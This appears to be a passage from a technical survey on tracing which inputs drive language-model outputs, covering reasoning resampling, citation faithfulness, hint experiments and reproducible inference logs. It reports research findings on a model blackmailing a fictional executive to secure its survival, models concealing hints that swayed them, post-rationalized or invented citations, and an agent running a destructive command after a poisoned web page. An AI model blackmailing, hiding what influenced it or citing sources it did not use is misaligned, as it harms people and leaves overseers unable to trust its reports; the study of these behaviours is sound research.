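Bogdan and colleagues also estimated direct effects by preventing later tokens from attending to a sentence while keeping the text fixed. These estimates had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with the resampling results, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some of the difference is noise, but the two tests also measure different things, so an auditor can't substitute attention blocking for resampling, even though it takes less compute.

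A model may write a deleted idea again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and counted the attempts. They used a test scenario in which a model can blackmail a man named Kyle by threatening to expose his affair. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them changed the outcome very little, with an importance of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences planning the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects.

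The measured effect of a sentence also depends on how researchers replace it. Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences to discourage blackmail, and these usually had almost no effect. Sentences with the same meaning, selected from the model's own continuations, sometimes reduced the rate of blackmail by up to 100%. An edited transcript can therefore make a sentence look unimportant because text that doesn't fit has little effect on the model.

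Another of their experiments shows a source affecting the output entirely through later text. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. For 40 questions on which the hint was effective, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning and had the model continue from there 100 times.

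The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so no single sentence produced the whole effect. The reasoning written with the hint also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that the model reconsidered less. The hint still affected the answer in these runs, even though it was no longer in the context and the remaining text didn't mention it. A method that scores only the text in the context could not have attributed the effect to the hint.

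*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or altering a single reasoning step rarely mattered, because the model could recover the answer from other steps. This is the same problem as with the repeated date. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps leave its probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of performance.

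Scores for single tokens are harder to interpret. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), the highest scores were mostly on whitespace, punctuation and words from the question. The indent token was the most frequent, and 29.5% of its occurrences scored in the top 5%. Li's experiments with cached decisions had also found important information stored at punctuation marks and line breaks. A high-scoring comma may be where the model stored a result, but a reader can't tell from the score which statement the result came from.

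Most of these experiments need the full reasoning and a way to restart the model partway through it, which outsiders usually don't have for the largest commercial models. Resampling also takes a lot of computation, since 100 continuations for each of 144 sentences means 14,400 continuations for one solution.

### LMLineage

LMLineage, the system that Hou and colleagues built, works alongside an agent without rerunning the model. It records each document, message, tool result and memory note as it arrives, and labels every sentence with its source. When the agent writes something, LMLineage searches the inputs for similar text and copies its labels to the new text.

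For each output sentence, it first finds the best-matching stretch of words, or window, in each input document:

score(w) = √(length of w) × (1/|s|) Σₜ maxᵤ cos(t, u)

The index t runs over the |s| words of the output sentence, and u runs over the words in the window w. The cosine measures how close two words are in meaning. The formula pairs each word of the sentence with its closest match in the window, and the square root favours longer windows. The system then compares the meaning of the whole sentence with that of each document's best window and chooses the closest document. The output sentence receives that window's labels, with each confidence multiplied by the similarity. The system assigns the remaining confidence to "the model".

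This lets labels carry through memory and compaction. Suppose a memory note has a similarity of 0.90 to something the traveller wrote. The note is then labelled 90% traveller and 10% model. If a later reply has a similarity of 0.70 to the note, the traveller's share of the reply is 0.90 × 0.70 = 63%, and the model's share rises to 37%. A summary passes on its labels in the same way, so a sentence can stay linked to a message that is no longer in the context.

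The percentages are less precise than they look. In this example, the model's share grows only because the wording changed, which is not evidence that the model added anything from its weights. For two of the models Hou and colleagues tested, stated confidence in a particular type of source differed from actual accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average. In longer sessions assembled from the test cases, the system identified the right type of source for only 55% to 63% of sentences. The labelled test set has 71 sentences, all in Chinese, and a language model helped label them.

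Matching windows worked better than matching whole documents or single sentences. For 84.5% of sentences, a window was closer in meaning to the output than the whole document was, because web pages contain menus and other irrelevant text. Comparing each output sentence with every input sentence was slower and less accurate. A web page with thousands of sentences will usually contain one that resembles the output by chance, while a user's message of two or three sentences is much less likely to.

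Hou and colleagues' system compares texts without running the model, so it would give the same labels if a person had typed the reply. They present it as a way to find which inputs caused which outputs, but it provides only a loose form of corroborative attribution, since similar text isn't always supporting text. "Refundable until 12 May" agrees with "not refundable after 12 May" but not with "not refundable until 12 May", which would probably match it just as well.

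In Tang and colleagues' tests, Tokengeist found most of the original sources when it used only similarity of meaning, but its edge F1 was 37.4% on ConFETTI and 14.7% on TauBench. This suggests that text matching can often locate where a fact entered a conversation but still get the route it took from there wrong.

The labels can still be useful. In one of Hou and colleagues' demonstrations, an agent drafted a memory note, and the labels showed that several sentences came from the system prompt. The agent receives that prompt every time, so the user could delete those sentences from the note. In another, an agent ran a destructive command, and the labels pointed to a poisoned passage on a web page. An investigator would still have to remove the passage and rerun the later steps to establish that it caused the command.

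## Citations and explanations written by the model itself

Most people who use an assistant see the citations in an answer and any reasons the model gives for it, but not removal scores or attribution graphs. The model generates citation markers as tokens, like the rest of the answer, using the context and its weights. The inputs that lead it to cite a passage may therefore differ from those that led it to write the sentence before the marker.

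### Correct citations and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the model also used that document. Most evaluations check only correctness, often with a language model as the judge. Wallat and colleagues call one common failure *post-rationalization*, in which the model answers from its weights and then looks for a document that seems to support the answer, perhaps only by matching words.

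In the example about Germany's capital, a model that answers from memory might cite a document that says only that Berlin has the best nightlife, because it contains the word "Berlin". A correctness check would catch this citation, but it would miss a citation of a document that happens to agree with the model's memorized answer.

A correct citation may be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true, but not for one who needs to know whether the answer would have changed if the document had said something else. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where the documents are hard to read and a citation can create trust that few readers can test.

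Two conditions have been proposed for a faithful citation. First, if the relevant information in the document changes, the statement should change too, or the model should rely on other evidence or its memory. Second, adding irrelevant text to the context should not change the citation, as long as the answer stays the same.

Some papers use "faithful" to mean correct. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) reports that the "faithfulness" of a small model's citations rose from 0.45 to 0.58 when the model saw 1,500 characters of each retrieved paper instead of 400. This figure is the share of cited claims that the cited source supports, so it doesn't measure whether the model used the source. *ProvenAI* (2026) avoids this confusion by separately scoring whether the answer is right, whether the citations match the expected documents, and whether removing a document changes the answer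 or its citations.

### Moving a citation by planting words

Wallat and colleagues tested the condition about irrelevant text on Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model trained for retrieval-augmented generation. They took short statements from its answers, usually two to four tokens long, appended them to other documents and asked the question again. The old statement reappeared in 63% to 70% of cases. In those cases, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the original answer had cited it for something else.

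They didn't measure how often the model would have cited those documents anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control, using the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The software takes the four consecutive words of a sentence that have the most characters in total, and appends them to a passage that the sentence didn't cite.
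3. The model answers again with the same prompt. The software finds the new sentence closest to the original one and checks whether it cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman television episode that mentions neither the actor nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

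The control is a run on the same context without the planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

Khan and Bhuyan tried three places for the words. The ranges below cover four collections of questions:

| Passage that received the words | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Attributable rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
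| Retrieved, but not cited in the answer | 2.9% to 14.8% | 0% | +2.9 to +14.8 |
| Swapped in from a different question | 2.2% to 10.8% | 0% to 0.9% | +2.1 to +10.8 |
| Already cited for another sentence | 78.9% to 89.6% | 100% | −21.1 to −10.4 |

The rates of 79% to 90% result from how the researchers chose the passages, so they are weaker evidence of post-rationalization than they appear. The original answer already cited each of these passages somewhere, so an unchanged run would cite all of them again. Planting the words made the citations less common. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the attributable rate was 10.6 to 19.7 points, though only one collection had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

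Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from the same kind of passage. They also counted only citations for the matching statement, which should avoid most of this problem. Their higher rates probably have other causes as well. Command R+ can attach several citations to one statement, so it could cite the altered document as well as the original, whereas Khan and Bhuyan's model could cite only one.

### Three agents trained to answer correctly

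Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other teams had trained from the same Qwen model. The teams used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and gave the reward mainly for final answers that matched a reference. The table shows how often each model cited the altered passage when it was one the original answer hadn't cited:

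| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The first three collections use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web pages. Across the three Wikipedia collections, the base model's rate is 145 of 1,123 sentences, or about one in eight. Khan and Bhuyan put it at roughly one in seven, which fits Natural Questions and HAGRID. The rate on RAGTruth is much lower, which shows that a figure from one collection doesn't describe a model in general.

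None of the agents did clearly better than the base model. The only statistically clear difference was that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth, by 3.0 points. The study could reliably detect differences of about seven points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. This isn't surprising, because an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward.

The agents had been trained to run their own searches, but in this study they received five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the questions from Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the base model, perhaps because Search-R1 would normally have searched again. The agents might cite differently when they run their own searches. The study also had no comparison model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

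### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan's test doesn't establish their view that a citation that moves "was never evidence of where the answer came from". Once the words are added, the altered passage contains part of the claim, and a model told to answer only from the passages might cite it for that reason. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading and say they haven't checked any of the moved citations by hand. They also always put the words at the end of the passage, so a preference for text in that position could have affected the results.

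The original citation may have been faithful even if the model chose it by matching words. A passage that supplies an answer usually shares words with it, so a model that took Ledger's name from the article could then have cited the right passage by looking for that name. The moved citation shows that matching words can determine what this model cites, but it doesn't show where the first answer came from.

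An unchanged citation doesn't prove faithfulness either. The model might answer from memory and keep citing the article about Ledger because that article still shares more words with the answer than the altered passage does.

To find out where the answer came from, an investigator has to change the fact itself, as Abbas and colleagues did with dates. Here, the investigator would replace Ledger's name with another actor's throughout the passages and their titles, then check which name the model gives. Abbas and colleagues discard cases where the model gives neither value or both, and they exclude values that appear in the question. Running both tests on the same answers would show how many of the movable citations were also unfaithful.

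### How one model decides whether to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that control citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an unrelated document of the same form. For example, the relevant document might say "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the question would ask for Uganda's capital. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

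They then used *activation patching*, which copies internal values from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. The output here was the difference in score between an opening bracket, which would start a citation, and a full stop, which would end the sentence without one:

score = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated)

Suppose the bracket leads by 4 with the relevant document and trails by 2 with the unrelated one. If copying one component's values into the unrelated run makes the bracket lead by 1, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so that component restores half the difference.

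In the first layer, the MLP adds information to "Uganda" in the document, and later components pass it to "Uganda" in the question. The question's wording is identical in both runs, yet swapping the internal values at "Uganda" in the question between them was enough to restore or break the citation. In effect, the model had marked the name as one that also appeared in the document.

Many attention heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 then contribute. Disrupting a single head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the model's preference for citing, but copying in the correct values for any one head typically restored only 10% to 30%. This would be expected if the model cited only when several conditions all held. Components in later layers, including an MLP in layer 16 and a head in layer 24, raise the score of the bracket relative to the full stop as the model finishes the answer.

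van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the document and the question. They had expected the internal values at the answer itself ("Kampala") to be central if citation depended on how the model produced the answer, but these weren't among the most decisive. They suggest that the model may decide whether to cite in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

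The experiment can't confirm this, because van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced the answer. Their unrelated documents were also random sentences, which would almost always be about something else, so checking for the name was enough to tell the two kinds of document apart. A document about Uganda that didn't name its capital would better test whether the model checks for anything more.

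They also strengthened or weakened the components they had found. Multiplying the outputs of citation-promoting components by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with little effect on the answers. Multiplying those of the necessary components by 0.6 removed nine of 13 unwanted citations. But strengthening the components across the whole set of questions slightly increased citations of irrelevant documents along with correct ones. The components seem to control how readily the model cites, and strengthening them doesn't make its citations depend on whether it used the document.

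The same components had some effect when tested on 6,808 HotpotQA questions, which involve several documents. The share of answers that cited exactly the required documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. With a slightly larger multiplier, the number of correct answers with correct citations rose from 4 to 124, still under 2% of the total. The main experiments used one small model, one document at a time and short sentences built from a template, so larger models may work differently.

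### Influences that get no citation

A list of citations can also be incomplete. In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) studied GraphRAG agents, which search a knowledge graph. This is a network of entities, such as people, films and places, joined by relations such as "directed by". The agents typically visited 10 to 12 entities per question and cited about two.

Terrenzi and colleagues removed different parts of the graph and had each agent answer again. One agent could search and cite freely, another had to submit its evidence before its answer, and a third could mention only entities it had visited. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 25:

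| Entities removed | Free agent | Evidence first | Visited only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Those the agent cited | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| The same number of others, at random | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| All except those it cited | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| Those it visited but didn't cite | 17 | 17 | 15 |

Removing the cited entities hurt performance much more than removing others at random, so the citations identified important evidence. But the two restricted agents usually couldn't answer from the cited entities alone. When Terrenzi and colleagues restored the rest of the graph but blocked the text attached to uncited entities, these agents' scores recovered to 15 and 16. The uncited entities may therefore have mattered mainly as a route to the evidence.

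The direct evidence about uncited entities is weaker. Without them, each agent lost only two or three correct answers. Removing them changed 32% to 44% of all answers, but removing a few random entities changed 31% to 36%. The study reports no repeat runs on an unchanged graph, which would show how much answers vary by chance. The results suggest that uncited material can affect an answer, but 25 questions are too few to show how often.

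Research agents complicate this further, because one model may read the web pages while another writes the report. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated reports by 14 models and found that the links consistently led to working, relevant pages. The pages supported the reports' claims less often, and more searching made this worse.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors through three open-source research systems. In each, "searchers" summarise or extract text from web pages, "researchers" write notes from the results, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. For a faulty sentence in the report, the method finds passages in the orchestrator's input that could support it. If the sentence matches that input and has the right citations, the method examines the agent that wrote the supporting passage, and so on back to the web pages.

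At each stage, it looks for four kinds of error. The agent may have made a claim that its input doesn't support, relied on input that had no citation, left out the citation altogether, or cited only some of the sources needed. The results for the final reports were:

| System | Claims that their citations supported | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
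| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

An agent that makes many mistakes doesn't necessarily cause most of the errors in the report. In AI-Q, 70.8% of sentences sampled from the researchers' notes had mistakes, compared with 30.9% of the orchestrator's, but the orchestrator decided what went into the report. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached invented statistics to sources that didn't contain them. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model for every role, while the other two systems use stronger models for the orchestrator, which may explain the difference.

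Hirsch and colleagues then separately tested two changes to AI-Q, giving the orchestrator extracts from the web pages instead of the researchers' notes, and telling it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of supported claims from 64.5% to about 70% on a larger set of 50 questions. The standard errors were three to four points, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

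The method compares texts, so it finds where an error could have entered the system but doesn't test what caused it. A finding that an agent relied on uncited input means that such input was needed to support the sentence. The judge was also a language model, GPT-5 mini, and its labels exactly matched those of human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences.

### Reasons the model gives in words

A model's written explanations also raise this problem. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes how a model's reasoning on a legal question may name a real and relevant statute or case that has no effect on its verdict.

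Researchers often test a model's explanations by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and an explanation that doesn't mention the hint is incomplete. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models' answers shifted towards A, but their explanations gave other reasons.

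In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints as little as 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, information hidden in metadata and an apparent way to fool the grader.

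Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the models' reasoning with their final replies in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the hinted wrong answer:

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning but not the reply | 55.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| In the reply, with or without the reasoning | 32.8% |

A reader who saw only the reply would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of these cases, and one who also saw the reasoning would have missed it in about one in eight. The models varied widely, with Step-3.5-Flash mentioning the hint only in its reasoning in 94.7% of cases and Qwen3.5-27B in 19.6%. The professor's opinion appeared in both the reply and the reasoning in 58.8% of the cases it influenced, while hints based on unethically obtained information mostly appeared in the reasoning alone.

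These figures depend on detecting words related to the hint. If a model wrote "the professor says B, but I should check", that would count as a mention even if the rest of its reasoning didn't show how much the opinion affected its answer. The detection could also miss an acknowledgement phrased in unusual words.

A hint experiment can show that an explanation left out an influence, but it can't show that the explanation is otherwise accurate. It also works only because the researchers know which hint they inserted. An auditor reading an ordinary explanation doesn't know which influences to look for, so an explanation that mentions no suspicious influence is only weak evidence that there was none.

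### Training models to cite better

Most training for citation rewards a model for citing documents that support its sentences. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model represents a citation marker. Normally, the marker for document 3 means little more than "3". In C2-Cite, its vector is the average of the vectors for the words in document 3, and a separate component learns when to cite and which document to choose. On three collections of questions, C2-Cite averaged 53.2 out of 100 for citation quality, compared with 50.3 for the best earlier method. The paper describes this 2.9-point difference as a 5.8% improvement. A language model judged whether each document supported the sentence that cited it, but the evaluation did not include changing or removing documents to check whether the answer depended on them.

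The reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, works similarly. It weights the quality of the citations' content at 60% and their format at 40%. For the content score, a judge model rates how well the cited extract supports the sentence. A model that answered from memory and then found a matching extract would get full marks.

Rewarding a model for supported sentences can make its answers worse. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) points out that the easiest way to write a supported sentence is to copy one from the passages. Several existing methods raised the reward, but two judge models did not prefer any method's answers to the untrained model's. The paper proposes giving credit only for sentences the model writes itself. The judges rated the answers from this approach about as good as the untrained model's and better than those from the other methods.

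Removing a citation reward may also do little harm to the rest of the answer. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes another research agent, compares continued training from the same point with and without such a reward. The average scores on four tests were 60.6 with it and 61.2 without it. These scores measure the overall quality of the answers, so they don't show what happened to the citations.

*SelfCite* (2025) uses a reward that comes much closer to measuring use:

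reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C \ E)

Here r is a statement, E is the set of sentences it cites, and C \ E is the context without them. The reward is high when the cited sentences alone make the statement likely and the rest of the context doesn't.

In the earlier example, passages A and B give the same date. The answer had a probability of 0.90 with both passages, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.10 with neither. Citing only A gives a reward of log(0.88/0.88), which is zero, because B can replace A. Citing both gives log(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2. The reward therefore encourages the model to cite every copy of a fact, whereas leave-one-out would undervalue each copy.

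If the model can state the fact without the cited sentences, the two probabilities are close together and the reward is near zero even for a correct citation, so it does little to train the model to choose a supporting passage over an irrelevant one. The calculation also keeps the earlier statements in place, so the reward measures only the direct effect of the cited sentences.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their test in training to penalise the model whenever its citation follows planted words. This could teach a model to ignore misleading matches. But a model that answered from memory and consistently cited the most relevant passage would avoid the penalty, so the training would not necessarily make citations faithful.

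Another approach is to train models to report what influenced them. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) favours reasoning from which another model can predict how the answer would change with the input. To collect enough good examples, it samples several pieces of reasoning per question and, if none qualifies, has a language model rewrite the reasoning. Typically, 85% of questions have a suitable example among eight samples, and if rewriting succeeds for half of the rest, the total reaches 92.5%.

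*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that training can improve such reports. Its authors compared the model's answers with and without a passage, then checked whether the model credited the passage only when it had changed the answer:

| Model | Credited the passage when it was influential | Credited it when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98% | 65% |
| After training, three runs | 86% to 92% | 21% to 38% |

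Training made the models' reports more accurate, but didn't necessarily change how they used the passages. The improvement also depended on the training examples. A model trained only on examples of whether a user's suggestion influenced its answer credited influential passages just 15% of the time.

The test used multiple-choice questions and a single comparison answer for each, so some of its labels may reflect chance. On a second set of questions, misleading passages were influential in only five to eight cases, too few to measure accuracy. If half the passages in an application were influential, the report "I used this passage" would be right about 60% of the time before training and between 69% and 81% afterwards. If fewer passages were influential, a larger share of these reports would be wrong.

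## Recording a run so that it can be repeated

Removal tests, attention scores and resampling all start from the exact tokens the model had when it wrote a statement. A visible chat transcript isn't enough to reconstruct those tokens. The traveller saw only 55% of the tokens the model had when it wrote her refund date, and different turns ranked highest in Tang and colleagues' traces when the system prompt was missing.

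Even the complete text may not be enough to repeat a run, because the same text can correspond to more than one sequence of tokens. A model might write "refundable" as two tokens, while software that later tokenizes the finished answer might encode it as one. Any scores computed from the second sequence would then be based on an input the model never had.

### What the log has to contain

| What to keep | Why |
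|---|---|
| The tokens of the assembled context, for every call to the model | They include the system prompt, role markers, retrieved passages and anything the provider added |
| The tokens of the answer and of any reasoning | Each one became input to the next step |
| The exact model version and its number format | An update can change both the answer and the attribution scores |
| Sampling settings and the random seed | They determine which token the software picked from the probabilities |
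| The version of the document index, the search settings and the ranked candidates | They let an investigator test what a passage just below the cut-off would have done |
| Tool results as returned | The same call may return something else tomorrow |
| Each summary, with the text it replaced | The summary alone can't show what it left out |
| The serving software, the type and number of chips, and the batch size | They affect rounding, as explained below |

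Usually no single party has everything needed to repeat a run. The developer has the search results, but the provider may add text to the request, clear old tool results or encrypt the reasoning, so only the provider can record the final tokens. The log should also show whether the software recomputed its cached vectors after deleting text, since old vectors can still carry information from the deleted text.

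The seed matters because software draws tokens at random in a way that it can reproduce. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a method that most modern serving programs use:

token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, gᵢ is a random number generated from the seed, and T is the temperature, which sets how much chance affects the choice. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.5, and their random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9. At a temperature of 1, the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the software picks the second token. Anyone with the seed can generate the same 0.1 and 0.9. At a temperature of zero, the random numbers have no effect, and the software always picks the token with the highest logit.

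### Different answers at temperature zero

With no random numbers involved, the same prompt should always give the same answer. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round after each addition and the result can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4:

| Order | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One number at a time | 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and so do the next two sums | 100 |
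| In two pairs | 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101 | 101 |

Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format coarse enough that the order of addition can change a sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

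The order depends on how many requests the server is processing at once, because servers group simultaneous requests into a batch to make better use of the chips. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with a row of four numbers. If the batch has only one row, the chip splits it between two processors, each of which adds a pair. If the batch has four rows, there is enough work for each processor to take whole rows and add them one number at a time. These are the two orders in the table. Other users' traffic can therefore change an answer even though none of their text enters the context.

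Yuan and colleagues say that the order depends on how the chip schedules its parallel threads. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that this scheduling is not why results vary. It points out that a chip repeating the same multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time, and that a server given exactly the same set of requests would too. But the load on the server changes from one moment to the next, and the batch size changes with it.

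To see how much this matters, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". With *batch-invariant* kernels, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. (A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip.)

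Queens is part of New York City, so both birthplaces are correct, but an attribution for a later sentence in one answer may have no counterpart in the other.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, looked at where such splits begin. They compared 32,640 next-token choices made by a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, when run alone and in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 choices, about 0.2%, all at positions where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3% of positions were that close. Running the model alone a second time changed nothing, which supports Thinking Machines Lab's explanation. In a separate comparison of number formats, batching changed 320 choices in bfloat16, 45 in a more precise 16-bit format and none in a 32-bit format.

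At a rate of 0.2% per token, long answers can't be repeated reliably. If each token independently had that chance of changing, a 300-token answer would have about a 45% chance of at least one change. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, batching had no effect on inputs of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of positions. An auditor who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that its runs can always be repeated exactly.

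Changing the hardware can also change the output. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the 12 combinations in bfloat16, and zero in 32-bit precision.

### What serving software offers

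Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have a mode that removes the effect of batching. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode that an operator turns on with a single setting. The mode is still in beta, but its developers have tested it on models as large as DeepSeek-V3.1. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a similar mode for SGLang, which also accepts a seed for each request. In one test of 50 runs, SGLang gave 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in the new mode.

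These modes make the server slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, 1,000 short answers from an eight-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34% and recommends its mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

The slowdown can be greater for large models. Zhao and colleagues timed one step of a batch of 32 requests at 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones, and 32.6 with their own system, CoRun. CoRun processes each prompt separately, then adds dummy entries to keep the batch size constant while the model generates output, so it can still use most of the faster kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes applying determinism only to the requests that need it, so an operator could accept the slowdown for refund decisions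 but avoid it for small talk.

CoRun guarantees identical output only with the same weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and split of the model across chips. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* relaxes the last condition with kernels that give the same results for different numbers of chips.

A deterministic mode also has to be on when the model writes the original answer. If an investigator turns it on afterwards, the new answer will be repeatable but may not be the one the user received. The setting is on the server, so a developer using a provider's API can't turn it on.

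### Competition for experts

In some models, other users' inputs can affect an answer for reasons unrelated to rounding. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert can accept. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, point out that when tokens from different inputs are grouped together, they compete for these places. The same text can therefore produce a different output in a different batch, even though the model is deterministic for the batch as a whole.

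*Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) gives code for one such limit:

capacity of each expert = γ · N · k / E

N is the number of tokens in the group, k is the number of experts requested for each token, E is the number of experts, and γ is a factor that the operator chooses. With 16 tokens, two experts per token, eight experts and γ = 1, each expert processes only the four tokens that score highest for it, so it skips a token from the traveller's question that ranks fifth. That token might have ranked fourth if the batch had contained a different token from a stranger's request.

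Unlike rounding, which depends mainly on the size of the batch and changes the last digits of a calculation, competition depends on what other users wrote and changes which weights process a token. Adding numbers in a fixed order therefore wouldn't remove it. Competition is also an exception to the earlier rule that a source must be present to be influential, because another user's text can affect the answer without being in the context, where context attribution could score it.

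Not every mixture-of-experts model has this problem. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the model drops no tokens when it generates answers. But the serving method can introduce a similar effect. *BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) proposes loading only a limited set of experts for each batch, chosen by their estimated importance to all the tokens in it. A token whose preferred expert isn't loaded goes to the next-ranked one. An auditor would therefore have to ask the provider how it serves the model, because the model's published design doesn't show whether the problem arises.

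### Repeating the answer and rescoring it

An investigator with a good log can repeat the run or rescore the recorded answer. Repeating the run means having the model write a new answer from the recorded input. Rescoring means computing the probability of the recorded answer under the recorded input, as leave-one-out and ContextCite do.

Rescoring avoids sampling variation because the recorded tokens stay in place, so a rounding difference at token 103 can't change the tokens that follow. Rescoring doesn't avoid numerical variation, because the probabilities still shift slightly. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, two runs had written the same text up to a point where the next word could be "know" or "have". The probability of "know" was 49.75% in one run and 46.64% in the other.

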